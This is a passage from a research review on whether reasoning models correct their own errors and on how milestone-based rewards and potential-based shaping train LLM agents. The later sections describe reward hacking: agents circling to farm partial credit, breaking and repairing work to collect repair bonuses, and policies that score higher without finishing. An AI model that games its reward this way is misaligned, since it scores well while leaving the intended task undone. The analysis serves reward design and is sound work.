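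Researchers disagree about whether the text models write after reaching an answer corrects mistakes. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined this text in 3,427 maths solutions from each of eight reasoning models. Over 90% of the later passages kept the same answer or stayed right, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The later text used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of first answers rose by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the gain from later reflection grew by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

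The 2% figure understates how often models repair errors, because many of these passages follow an answer that is already right. When Kang and colleagues used a detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first answer, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. That 3.8-point drop equals a fifth of the answers that were wrong at that stage. Their method also counts corrections made before the first full answer as part of that answer, so a model that catches an arithmetic slip halfway through a derivation is treated as getting it right the first time. Some of the 4.6 and 7.7 points could therefore come from better repair before the first full answer.

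d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy at any point in a solution. They found them in 6.31% of more than a million solutions, and the changes became neither more common nor more helpful with training. On maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was right in 14.4% of the solutions that changed course and 32.7% of those that didn't. The gap shrank to between 6 and 8 points when they compared attempts at the same problem.

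A model may change course because an attempt is already going badly, so changing course could help and still be associated with lower accuracy. The training was also light, raising this model's maths accuracy only from 31% to 35%. A more informative test was to prompt the models to reconsider, which raised maths accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%. Prompting changed 50,574 answers from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong, so the models could fix many errors they had not revisited on their own.

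*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) similarly reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5% for errors in a model's own output, although models do respond to errors in text from someone else. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after the error led to more corrections. *FoE* (2026), a study of how errors spread through long reasoning, found that reflection removed very few of them. When Qwen-8B in its thinking mode wrote several solutions to one problem, it reflected 62.5% less often in the last than in the first.

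Studies that disturb a model in the middle of its reasoning give more favourable results. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning of nine models at five points, for example by adding a wrong step or a false fact, and sampled eight continuations each time. In most cases, a majority of the continuations still reached the right answer on nearly every problem. Expressions of doubt seemed to help, since rewording that removed them lowered accuracy. Recovery could also take much longer reasoning, with some disturbances more than tripling its length.

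However, von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved, and most of the errors came from outside the model. Several of the models had also learned to reason by imitating another model, so their robustness can't be attributed to an outcome reward alone. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) studied errors that models made themselves. On some tasks that require step-by-step work, reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary chat models. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, the chat models recovered more often.

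In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) come closest to a before-and-after test of outcome training. They gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some with an inserted arithmetic error, and checked whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it did so after 47.1% of the faulty passages and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The model raised more false alarms, but "wait" also became a better indicator of whether a passage contained an error.

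Kou and colleagues also found reason for caution about automated counts of reflection. The estimated share of sentences containing a real revision rose from 1.3% to 15.9% over training based on human experts' labels for 60 sentences, but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% based on one language model's labels for the same sentences. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also used a language model as a judge, though its labels agreed well with human labels on maths.

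Together, the studies suggest that reasoning models often repair an error partway through a solution but seldom change an answer once they have reached it. An agent's task is more like the first case, because the agent can keep working until it takes an action it can't reverse.

### Repairs that the policy almost never tries

The claim that outcome training creates reflection from nothing has held up less well. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote "wait" and re-examined its work. R1-Zero did so more often, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate.

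Kou and colleagues tracked the use of "wait" in many more models. In 18 training runs that began with a model that hardly ever wrote the word, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word stayed rare in 17 of them. When researchers fine-tuned 14 such models on written reasoning, 13 began using it. A model can check its work without writing "wait", so these results are evidence more about word choice than about the skill of checking. They are still consistent with how reinforcement learning works.

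GRPO can reinforce an action only after the policy has tried it, so the earlier arithmetic for rare successes also applies to rare repairs. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B typically gave its wrong action a probability of 0.999, which leaves at most 0.001 for any repair. A repair would therefore appear in at most 0.8% of groups of eight rollouts, or one in 125. If only a tenth of rollouts reached the error state, that would drop to about one group in 1,250. The rollout would still have to complete the task for the repair to earn any credit. This calculation is pessimistic, because learning a similar repair elsewhere might make this one more likely.

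Measurements by Zhu and colleagues also suggest that training mostly recombines what a model can already do. On Terminal-Bench, the average negative log-probability of an action under the original model was only slightly higher for the trained model's actions (12.20) than for the original model's own (10.25). But the trained model's whole successful rollouts were far more probable under the trained policy than under the original. The log of the ratio between those two probabilities reached about 228, compared with 26 for the original model's successful rollouts. The second measure includes the written reasoning and the first covers only actions, so some of the difference may come from how the model words its reasoning.

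Training can also make a policy's behaviour narrower. In *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), small agents trained on simple games began with varied reasoning but often ended up repeating the same phrases. Models trained to answer a question twice can likewise learn to leave the first answer unchanged. An outcome reward evidently does not preserve every habit that looks like self-correction. Kou and colleagues taught one model to write "wait" and then trained it with an outcome reward. Its use of the word fell from 7.52 times per thousand tokens to none, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

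Starting rollouts from a failure gives the policy more chances to find a rare repair. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) starts them from partial wrong solutions to maths problems, and reports that models became better at recovering from misleading early steps. But if the repair has a probability of only 0.001 even from that starting point, about 99% of groups of eight rollouts will still not contain it. Training the policy to copy a stronger model's successful repairs, as Xie and colleagues did before reinforcement learning, raises that probability directly.

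## How is reaching a milestone turned into a reward?

Designing a milestone reward means deciding what counts as a milestone, how to detect that an agent has reached one, how much reward to give, and which actions get the credit. Recent methods make these choices very differently, but in their own tests, they all raise the task completion rate by about 4 to 24 percentage points over training that rewards only completion. None of the tests shows whether the agents became better at recovering from mistakes.

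### Where milestones come from

The most direct approach is to write rules that detect when a milestone is reached. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this in a method called BEACON, which uses an indicator $m(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ that equals 1 when an action completes a subgoal and 0 otherwise. In ALFWorld, it equals 1 when the agent picks up an object or finishes heating it. In WebShop, it equals 1 when a page change brings the agent closer to the right product. ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, has a built-in signal for completed subgoals. Such rules take little compute to run, but someone has to write them for each new environment.

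ADMIRE, the phone-agent method of Zheng and colleagues, takes its milestones from the agent's own successful rollouts. GPT-4o lists the key steps in a rollout, such as "Search button clicked", and revises the list if the agent later finds a better route, such as using a search bar instead of scrolling. Human graders gave the final lists an average of 4.42 out of 5. However, ADMIRE has no milestones for a task until the agent has completed it once, so it can't help while every attempt is failing, which is when partial credit would be most useful.

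*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers milestones from statistics. It merges eight rollouts of the same task into a graph, in which each distinct observation is a point and each action is an arrow to the next point. A state is a candidate milestone if any successful rollout passed through it before the end, and a candidate trap if it keeps recurring but appears only in failed rollouts.

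MileGPO needs no rules and no second model, but different rollouts have to pass through the same states. In ALFWorld and WebShop, about 74% of actions start from a state that several rollouts share. Half-finished programs rarely match across rollouts, which also limited GiGPO. MileGPO also needs at least one success in the group. If all eight rollouts fail, it gives no positive credit and can only penalise states that the agent kept returning to.

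A stronger model can also write the milestones before the agent starts. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro for this in a training method called MiRA. For example, if the task is to review the to-do items on the code-hosting site GitLab and open the first one, the milestones are to log in, go to the to-do list, review it and open the first item.

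These milestones are available from the first attempt, but they can be wrong or unnecessary. Among rollouts that completed every subgoal, 79% completed the task. Only 60% of successful rollouts had completed every subgoal, and the rest found a route that skipped at least one. The share of subgoals completed was still a fairly good guide to progress. When a successful rollout is compared with a failed one, both picked at random, the successful one has the higher share 84% of the time, counting ties as half.

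### Detecting that an agent has reached a milestone

ADMIRE detects milestones by comparing text. At each step, a small language model called Sentence-BERT turns a description of the agent's action and the next unmet milestone into vectors, and the method measures how similar the vectors are. A similarity above 0.75 counts as reaching the milestone. The next one on the list then becomes the target, so the agent can't get credit for milestones out of order.

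On 500 pairs of actions and milestones labelled by people, this matching was right 81.3% of the time and took 11 seconds, compared with 85.4% and 780 seconds for GPT-4o. Speed matters because every step of every rollout is checked during training. Training was 12.7% slower with ADMIRE than with an outcome reward, and 132.8% slower when GPT-4o scored each step.

The fixed order prevents some false matches, but if the matcher misses one milestone, it can't match any later ones. The same can happen when the agent takes a different route from the one on the list. In a case study of a note-deleting task with four milestones, Zheng and colleagues found that agents trained with a fixed list often reached the first two but rarely triggered the others. With a list that GPT-4o kept revising, agents triggered all four throughout training.

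A more basic weakness is that the matcher looks at the agent's actions but doesn't check their results. In the sales example, an export from the wrong year would probably match the milestone "last quarter's orders exported" almost perfectly. A rule like BEACON's uses the change in the environment, so it could check the dates if someone had included them. MiRA has Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each subgoal from the history and the current page. This judge might catch the wrong year, but it costs more to run and can also make mistakes.

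### How much a milestone pays

ADMIRE pays differently for successful and failed rollouts. In a successful rollout, only the steps that reach a milestone earn anything extra, an amount equal to the similarity score $s_t$. Zheng and colleagues intend this to reinforce the decisive steps and leave out the redundant ones. In a failed rollout that reached $k$ of $K$ milestones, every step earns a base amount, and the steps that reached a milestone earn a bonus:

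$$R_{\text{mil}}(t) = \frac{k}{K} + 0.5\,s_t\,[\text{step } t \text{ reaches a milestone}],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The method multiplies this amount by a weight of $0.3 \times 0.99^{E}$, where $E$ is the number of training epochs so far, and adds it to the outcome reward that all the steps in a rollout share.

Suppose the sales agent reaches three of its four milestones, each with a similarity of 0.8, and then emails the sheet to the wrong address. At the start of training, each ordinary step earns a reward of $0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.225$, and each milestone step earns $0.3 \times (0.75 + 0.4) = 0.345$. If the agent delivers the sheet correctly, ordinary steps earn 1 and milestone steps earn 1.24. With these settings, a step in a failed rollout can earn at most 0.45, which is less than the 1 an ordinary step earns in a successful rollout.

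If the weight were 0.9 instead of 0.3, a milestone step in a failed rollout could receive a reward of up to 1.35, more than an ordinary step in a successful one. In the experiments, success rates stayed high for weights between 0.3 and 0.75 and declined at 0.9.

The factor of 0.99 shrinks the weight from 0.3 to about 0.11 after 100 epochs, so that completion matters more as training goes on. But agents trained without the decay did no worse, and they did slightly better (62.0% compared with 61.1%) on MobileMiniWob++, a set of 92 small tasks in a simulated phone app.

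BEACON rewards each action according to how close it is to the next milestone. An action $n$ steps before the milestone receives $0.95^n$ times the full reward, so the action that reaches the milestone receives the full reward and an action five steps earlier receives 77% of it. An agent that takes a slower route therefore receives less reward per step on average. Actions after the last milestone the agent reached receive no reward.

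MileGPO gives larger rewards for milestones that seem reliable. Suppose two of the eight rollouts succeed, and both visit a certain product page, as do two of the failed rollouts. Rollouts that visit this page succeed 50% of the time, 25 percentage points above the group's average. All eight rollouts visit the search page, so its success rate is no higher than the average. A milestone's score combines this difference with the share of successful rollouts that visit it and the number of links it has to other states.

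The method then raises a candidate milestone's score if an action leading into it moved the agent closer to the goal, or did better than the other actions that rollouts tried from the same state. It lowers the score if there is little evidence of either, unless enough of the successful rollouts passed through the candidate. An action gains credit for bringing the agent closer to a high-scoring milestone and loses credit for bringing it closer to a trap, but there is no penalty for moving away from a milestone. As Qian and colleagues acknowledge, the credit is therefore not potential-based shaping, which has to penalize moving away to leave the best policy unchanged.

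MiRA turns its subgoals into a continuous measure of progress. Suppose an agent completes the first of three subgoals at step 2 and the second at step 4, and finishes the task at step 9. The progress label rises in a straight line to ⅓ at step 2, then to ⅔ at step 4 and to 1 at step 9, so step 7 has a label of about 0.87. A second model $P$ learns to predict these labels from the history and the current page. During reinforcement learning, each action earns an extra reward of

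$$\alpha\,[P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)],$$

which is positive if predicted progress rises and negative if it falls.

Because the labels rise in a straight line between subgoals, a mistake and its repair both count as progress. If the agent opens the wrong page at step 5 and goes back at step 6, both steps move it closer to the third subgoal according to the labels. The detour has only an indirect effect, which is to lengthen the gap between subgoals and so lower the labels within it. Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind take the labels only from successful rollouts, in which progress never falls. The model therefore has no example of a label going down after a mistake, and it is unclear how well it would penalise one.

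### Which actions get the credit

In the earlier calculation with eight failed sales rollouts, the best one received an advantage of +2.32 for every step, including the one that mistyped the address. ADMIRE reduces this problem by comparing individual steps across the whole group instead of whole rollouts. A step that reaches a milestone then gets more credit than the steps around it. Every step in a failed rollout still gets the same base amount, whether it was right or wrong.

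BEACON separates them further by cutting each rollout into segments, each of which ends at a milestone. It then computes two advantages for every action. One is the usual group-relative advantage, based on whether the rollout completed the task. The other compares the action's reward $r_t$ with the average reward per step in the same segment, taken over all the rollouts $G_k$ that reached milestone $k$:

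$$A^{\text{seg}}_{i,t} = r_t - \frac{1}{|G_k|}\sum_{j \in G_k} \bar{r}^{(j)}_k.$$

Here $\bar{r}^{(j)}_k$ is rollout $j$'s average reward per step in that segment. The action's final advantage is the sum of the two.

Suppose one sales agent exports the right orders in four steps, while another exports the wrong year first, notices, and exports the right orders at step ten. If the milestone is worth 1, the first agent averages 0.93 per step and the second 0.80, so the group average is 0.865. In both rollouts, the step that produces the right export gets $1 - 0.865 = +0.135$. The wrong export at the start of the longer rollout gets $0.95^9 - 0.865 = -0.235$.

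The segment advantage thus discourages the mistake and encourages the repair, whereas an outcome reward treats them the same. This difference comes only from their positions in the segment. Even a necessary next step by the second agent, such as opening the database's list of tables, would get −0.20 because it came early in a long segment.

If the slower agent mistypes the manager's address at the end, its rollout never reaches the last milestone. The steps in the final segment then get no segment advantage, only the penalty for failing the task. For the steps that reached earlier milestones, the segment advantage can offset that penalty. If every rollout in the group fails, the completion advantage is zero and the segment advantage is the only training signal.

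Wang and colleagues justify cutting rollouts this way by assuming that once an agent reaches a milestone, what happens next depends on the current state and hardly at all on how it got there. That assumption is reasonable for picking up a mug, but it fails when the agent carries a hidden mistake past a milestone. For example, if the rule for removing refunds checks only that the table contains no refunds, a table from the wrong year passes, and the agent fails later because of a mistake in an earlier segment. Many of the mistakes in CUA-Recovery stayed hidden in this way.

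MileGPO compares actions that different rollouts took from the same state, as GiGPO does, and also compares whole rollouts. MiRA instead trains another model to estimate the chance of completing the task from each state. An action gets credit if the rewards that follow and the new estimate are better than the old estimate implied.

### Results on completing tasks

The table shows success rates from the four studies. The third column gives the best result that each study lists for a model of the same size trained without milestones.

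| Method, test and model size | Completion reward only | Best rival without milestones | With milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADMIRE, AndroidWorld (7B) | 39.7% | 40.5% | 44.0% |
| BEACON, ALFWorld (1.5B) | 72.8% | 86.1% | 91.4% |
| BEACON, WebShop (1.5B) | 56.8% | 65.0% | 75.6% |
| BEACON, ScienceWorld (1.5B) | 21.1% | 25.8% | 45.3% |
| MileGPO, ALFWorld (1.5B) | 77.9% | 92.7% | 94.6% |
| MileGPO, WebShop (1.5B) | 71.4% | 78.7% | 78.6% |
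| MiRA, WebArena-Lite (12B) | about 35% | 35.1% | 43.0% |

AndroidWorld consists of 116 tasks in 20 phone apps. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 32.8% of them before reinforcement learning. It solved 39.7% after training with an outcome reward and 36.2% after training with a process reward, for which GPT-4o scored each step. With ADMIRE, it solved 44.0%, five more tasks than with the outcome reward. The 3-billion-parameter model went from 18.1% to 26.7% with the outcome reward, 27.5% with the process reward and 31.0% with ADMIRE.

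Zheng and colleagues emphasise the hard tasks, where the original 7B model solved 14.3%, the model trained with the outcome reward solved 9.5%, and the model trained with ADMIRE solved 19.0%. These percentages correspond to 3, 2 and 4 tasks out of 21, so the results differ by only one or two tasks. The figures by difficulty also don't quite fit the overall result. They imply 63 easy, 32 medium and 21 hard tasks, and combining them gives ADMIRE's reported 44.0% overall but 36.2% for the outcome reward, instead of the reported 39.7%. The overall gain is better evidence for ADMIRE than the results on hard tasks.

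BEACON's largest reported gain is also on long tasks. In ALFWorld, it solved 92.9% of them, compared with 53.5% for GRPO. However, the figures for long tasks are identical to those for a single type of task, in which the agent must find and move two objects, so they may reflect something about that type of task. BEACON also did less well on medium-length tasks (87.0%) than on long ones. The results come from one training run per method.

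MiRA raised the model's success rate from 6.4% to 43.0% on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on realistic websites. Most of that rise came from imitating demonstrations, which had brought the model to 30.9% before reinforcement learning began. The fairest comparison is with the same training without the progress model, which levelled off at about 35%. MiRA was also 7.5 points ahead when each agent had eight attempts per task, so it increased the number of tasks the agent could solve at all, not just how reliably it solved them.

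The studies can't show which method is best, because their baselines differ too much. With the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO solves 50.0% of WebShop tasks in ADMIRE's tests, 56.8% in BEACON's and 71.4% in the results Qian and colleagues quote. None of the three studies reports a gain over GRPO on WebShop as large as that 21-point spread. MileGPO's gain on WebShop also depends on the baseline. It scored 3.8 points higher than the researchers' own rerun of GraphGPO, the graph method it extends, but the same as GraphGPO's published result.

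### Which parts of the reward matter

Tests that remove one component at a time are more informative than comparisons between studies because everything else stays the same. They suggest that a milestone reward helps only if the milestones are well placed. When Wang and colleagues cut BEACON's rollouts at random points, ALFWorld success fell from 91.4% to 74.2%, about the same as with GRPO. Dropping half of the real milestones lowered it only to 82.8%, so the method tolerates missing milestones much better than randomly placed ones.

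MileGPO's results also suggest that a state that successful rollouts pass through is not always a sign of progress. When MileGPO gave all its candidate milestones equal weight, the agent solved 89.7% of ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar settings and 73.8% of WebShop tasks. The GraphGPO rerun, which has no milestones, did slightly better on both (91.5% and 74.8%). Weighting the candidates by reliability raised the WebShop result to 77.2%, and the checks on local progress raised the ALFWorld result to 94.6%.

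Performance also depends on how a method spreads the reward within a segment. When BEACON rewarded only the step that reached the milestone, ALFWorld success fell to 81.2%. When it rewarded every step in the segment equally, success fell to 71.8%, slightly below GRPO. ADMIRE, by contrast, gives the same base reward to every step of a failed rollout, and removing that reward hurt performance more than any other change. The two results may be compatible, because ADMIRE's base reward reflects how far a failed rollout got compared with others, while equal rewards in BEACON remove the differences between steps.

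The reward signal still has to include task completion. Without the advantage based on completing the task, BEACON's success rate on ALFWorld fell to 23.4%. Wang and colleagues explain that segment rewards can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later. On WebShop, where reaching milestones is more closely tied to buying the right product, the success rate fell only to 67.9%.

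Revising the milestones during training made little difference for the 7B phone agent, which averaged 52.6% over AndroidWorld and MobileMiniWob++ with ADMIRE's revised lists and 52.2% with a fixed list written by people. For the 3B agent, revision added 2.3 points. The main advantage of generating the lists automatically is that nobody has to write them.

### Do progress estimates during a task make agents worse?

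Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, found that models completed fewer WebShop tasks when asked before each action how much of the task they had completed, which seems to count against progress signals. Across 256 tasks, success fell from 57.4% to 53.5% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. In one case, the model mistook an available colour for one already selected and put its progress at 80%.

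This experiment involved no training and no reward. The models estimated their own progress partway through a task, and the estimate became part of the prompt for the next action. Randomly chosen percentages also lowered success, so some of the harm may come from the extra text rather than from poor estimates.

Success rose to 59.6% and 47.3% when the models first saw examples of completed tasks, with the percentage of progress at each step marked in hindsight. The same examples with random percentages gave 57.8% and 45.3%, so nearly half of the average gain came just from seeing the examples. The accurate percentages added the rest, about five tasks out of 256.

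When Ma and colleagues then trained smaller models, the harm from asking for estimates mostly disappeared. On WebShop, agents that estimated their progress during training, but earned a reward only for completion, did 3 to 7 points better than agents trained without estimating. Using the estimates as a reward raised ALFWorld success by 5.2 points for a 7B model but lowered it by 12.9 points for a 1.5B model, compared with asking for estimates without rewarding them.

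In RePro, the model estimates its progress at each step as it works. Once the rollout ends, it rereads the whole record, including the outcome, and estimates its progress at each step again. Each action earns a tenth of the change in these hindsight estimates. The model earns further rewards if its original estimates agree with the hindsight ones, which trains it to judge its progress better during a rollout.

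RePro raised average WebShop success by 5.8 to 11.6 points, depending on model size. Some of this gain came from an initial stage in which the model imitated successful rollouts with progress estimates written by a stronger model. Agents with this stage but no hindsight reward peaked at 75.0%, 78.9% and 79.7%, compared with 81.6%, 83.6% and 84.4% for the full method. The hindsight reward therefore seems to add about 5 to 7 points.

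Progress information can also help an agent that has had no extra training. Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a checklist of subgoals and had it check at each step which ones it had completed. Success on WebArena-Lite rose from 23.0% to 32.1%. The checklist could have helped where the percentage estimates studied by Ma and colleagues hurt because a model can check specific facts, such as whether the to-do list is open, more easily than it can estimate a percentage. The benchmarks and models also differ, and the extra checking gives the model more time to reason. The drop Ma and colleagues found is a good reason not to ask an unprepared model for a percentage, but it is weak evidence against rewarding milestones.

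### Completion or recovery?

These studies report how many tasks the agents completed and sometimes how much partial credit they earned. None of them measures recovery, so a higher score could mean that an agent repaired its mistakes better or that it made fewer of them.

In MiRA's analysis of failures, an automatic classifier counted an agent as stuck if it failed while repeating the same actions. Agents got stuck in about 33% of rollouts after imitation, 25% after training with a rival method called WebRL, and 21% after MiRA. The agents may have learned to escape from loops, or they may have entered fewer. The share of rollouts in which the agent stopped with a wrong answer rose to about 31%. An agent that stops with a wrong answer has usually not noticed its mistake, so this gives no sign that the agents became better at spotting hidden errors.

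In failed WebShop rollouts by the 3B model, RePro's progress estimate dropped by more than ten points at some step in 30.6% of cases, compared with 3.0% for an agent that had only been asked to estimate its progress. These drops are limited evidence that the agent notices mistakes as it acts, because the model made RePro's estimates in hindsight, when it already knew that it had failed. Ma and colleagues also describe a rollout in which the agent recognised that its chosen product was unsuitable, reset its progress estimate to 0%, and then stayed stuck.

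Some of the designs give the agent little direct reason to recover from a mistake. In ADMIRE, progress through the list of milestones only goes forward. If the sales agent exports the right orders, accidentally overwrites them and exports them again, the second export earns no milestone reward. Only the outcome reward gives the agent a reason to redo the export. BEACON can favour a repair over the mistake before it, as in the ten-step example, but only if the agent goes on to reach the next milestone.

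A direct test would compare how agents trained with and without milestone rewards perform in the same error states and the same ordinary states, as Zhu and colleagues did for completion training.

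## When does partial credit change what the best behaviour is?

Partial credit changes the best behaviour when an agent can earn more by collecting credit than by completing the task. This can't happen if the agent has to give all the credit back by the end of the task, but then the credit doesn't change the total score, so it doesn't help training methods that score only whole rollouts. Agents usually keep the credit they earn from milestones, which gives these methods a training signal but risks favouring the wrong behaviour.

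### The bicycle that rode in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent trained to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned a reward for part of each lap and received no penalty for the rest.

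Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with an agent moving along a short row of positions. The agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back again earns 1. If there is no time limit and later rewards count in full, the agent always gains by making another round trip before reaching the goal.

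The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 from the reward for every step away from the goal. A step back then lowers the total reward by 4, and the round trip lowers it by 2, as it did before the designer added partial credit.

### Rewarding changes in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this solution works in general. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and adds the following reward when an action $a$ takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$:

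$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps later counts $\gamma^t$ times as much, so later rewards count in full when $\gamma = 1$. Adding $F$, a method called *potential-based shaping*, leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever potential the designer chooses.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the original reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows something more about the environment. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular task, but this isn't guaranteed in general.

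The proof is short if written for a whole rollout, as Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, does. If a rollout passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, the shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent gains $\gamma^t\,\Phi(s_t)$ when it enters an intermediate state and loses the same amount when it leaves, so only the shaping terms for the first and last states remain. The agent cannot affect the starting state. If the final state has a potential of zero, shaping changes the return of every rollout from that start by $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every policy's average return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of all policies, including nearly optimal ones, stays the same.

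The condition on the final state is easy to miss. Grześ gives an example in which an agent can finish in a state that earns 100 or in one that earns nothing. If the first has a potential of 10 and the second a potential of 1,000, entering them from a state with zero potential gives total rewards of $100 + 10\gamma$ and $1000\gamma$. The agent prefers the state that earns nothing whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. To prevent this, the designer has to set the potential to zero wherever a rollout stops, even if it stops only because it ran out of steps. The same state can keep its usual potential in rollouts that continue past it.

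The potential can also change during training without breaking the guarantee, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes, so a designer can keep improving it. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for a policy that controls the software around a language model. But its experiments set every potential to zero, so they reward only the final result and don't test whether shaping helps.

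Shaping would help most if $\Phi(s)$ were the best return the agent could still get from state $s$. Each mistake would then lower the agent's reward immediately, rather than at the end of the task. Designers don't know that return, but they can estimate it from milestones. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, an agent on a grid had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose by the same amount with each flag.

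### Errors and repairs in the sales task

Let $\Phi$ be the share of the sales task's four milestones that the agent's work currently satisfies, and let $\gamma = 1$. The table compares shaping with the hypothetical bonus from earlier, which gave ½ for replacing the wrong year's table. The comparison leaves out the reward for completing the task.

| Action | Milestones satisfied afterwards | Shaping reward | Repair bonus |
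|---|---|---|---|
| Export the right orders | 1 of 4 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Overwrite them with the wrong year | 0 of 4 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Export the right orders again | 1 of 4 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Overwrite them again | 0 of 4 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Export the right orders again | 1 of 4 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Total | | +0.25 | +1.00 |

Under shaping, the agent loses 0.25 with each error and regains it with each repair, so a cycle of error and repair earns nothing. With a repair bonus of $b$ and no penalty for the error, each cycle earns $b$. If $b$ is ½, two cycles earn as much as completing the task. Making $b$ smaller doesn't remove the incentive to make errors, because an agent with steps to spare can earn more by making and repairing another error before it finishes.

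With a discount factor slightly below 1, shaping still doesn't favour either leaving a correct table alone or breaking and repairing it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error followed by a repair reduces the return from shaping by $0.25 \times (1 - 0.99^2)$, or about 0.005. An agent that left the correct table alone for two steps would lose exactly the same amount.

A simpler way to stop the cycle is to reward each milestone only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which rollouts score best.

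### When unfinished work scores higher

Suppose the reward is the share of milestones reached by the end of the task. Policy A always reaches three of the four milestones but never delivers the sheet. Policy B delivers the correct sheet 60% of the time and reaches no milestones otherwise. A earns an average of 0.75 and B earns 0.60, so training favours A. If the reward counts only completion, A earns 0 and B still earns 0.60, so training favours B.

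The reversal happens because A keeps its credit when the rollout ends, and it doesn't require repeating a milestone. Shaping with a final potential of zero would subtract the 0.75 on A's last step, and adding an outcome reward would then put B ahead again.

A designer can reduce the risk of favouring partial progress over completion by giving milestones less weight. Suppose policy A never finishes but reaches 75% of the milestones on average, while policy B finishes 60% of the time and otherwise reaches none. If a completed rollout receives a reward of 1 and a failed one receives $w$ times its share of milestones, A averages $0.75w$ and B averages 0.60, so B stays ahead for any $w$ below 0.8. At $w = 0.3$, ADMIRE's initial weight for credit in failed rollouts, A averages only 0.225. That is still more than the 0.20 averaged by a policy that finishes 20% of the time and otherwise reaches no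 milestones. A low weight therefore gives the least protection when success is rare, which is also when partial credit is most useful.

Favouring A can be reasonable early in training. A already does three-quarters of the work and has only one more step to learn, so it may improve faster than a policy that succeeds by an unreliable route. The danger is that A never learns the last step and the reward keeps favouring it.

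### Why whole-rollout scoring cancels shaping

Potential-based shaping seems to offer partial credit without this danger, but it can have no effect in group-based methods such as GRPO. As *TAPO* (2026) describes, these methods calculate a rollout's advantage from the sum of its rewards. With $\gamma = 1$ and a final potential of zero, shaping changes every sum by the same $-\Phi(s_0)$. The group's mean changes by that amount too and the standard deviation doesn't change, so every advantage stays the same.

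In the earlier example of eight failed sales rollouts, shaping would add the milestone credit along the way and subtract it at the end. Each rollout's total reward would be zero, so the policy would again learn nothing from the reward.

Using a discount factor below 1 doesn't solve this, and can introduce an error if the algorithm adds up the rewards without discounting them. The potentials then no longer cancel, and each step that begins with potential $\Phi$ lowers the total by an extra $(1-\gamma)\,\Phi$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that reaches three milestones and works for another 50 steps before failing loses about 0.375, so it would score below an agent that stayed in the wrong year throughout.

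Shaping can therefore help only if the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps, and its effect then depends on how the algorithm does so. Suppose an algorithm scores each action by adding up all the rewards from that action to the end. Shaping subtracts $\Phi(s_t)$, the potential of the state in which the agent acted, from that score. In the failed rollout with the mistyped address, the first export gets 0 and the mistyping step gets −0.75, so the blame moves to the step that wasted the earlier work.

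Shaping also makes no difference if the algorithm compares only actions taken from the same state, as GiGPO does in part, and still counts all the rewards to the end, because shaping then subtracts the same potential from every action. Shaping is more useful when the algorithm scores an action by its immediate reward plus a learned estimate of what will follow. The algorithm can then respond to losing a milestone before the rollout ends.

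### Progressive point matching

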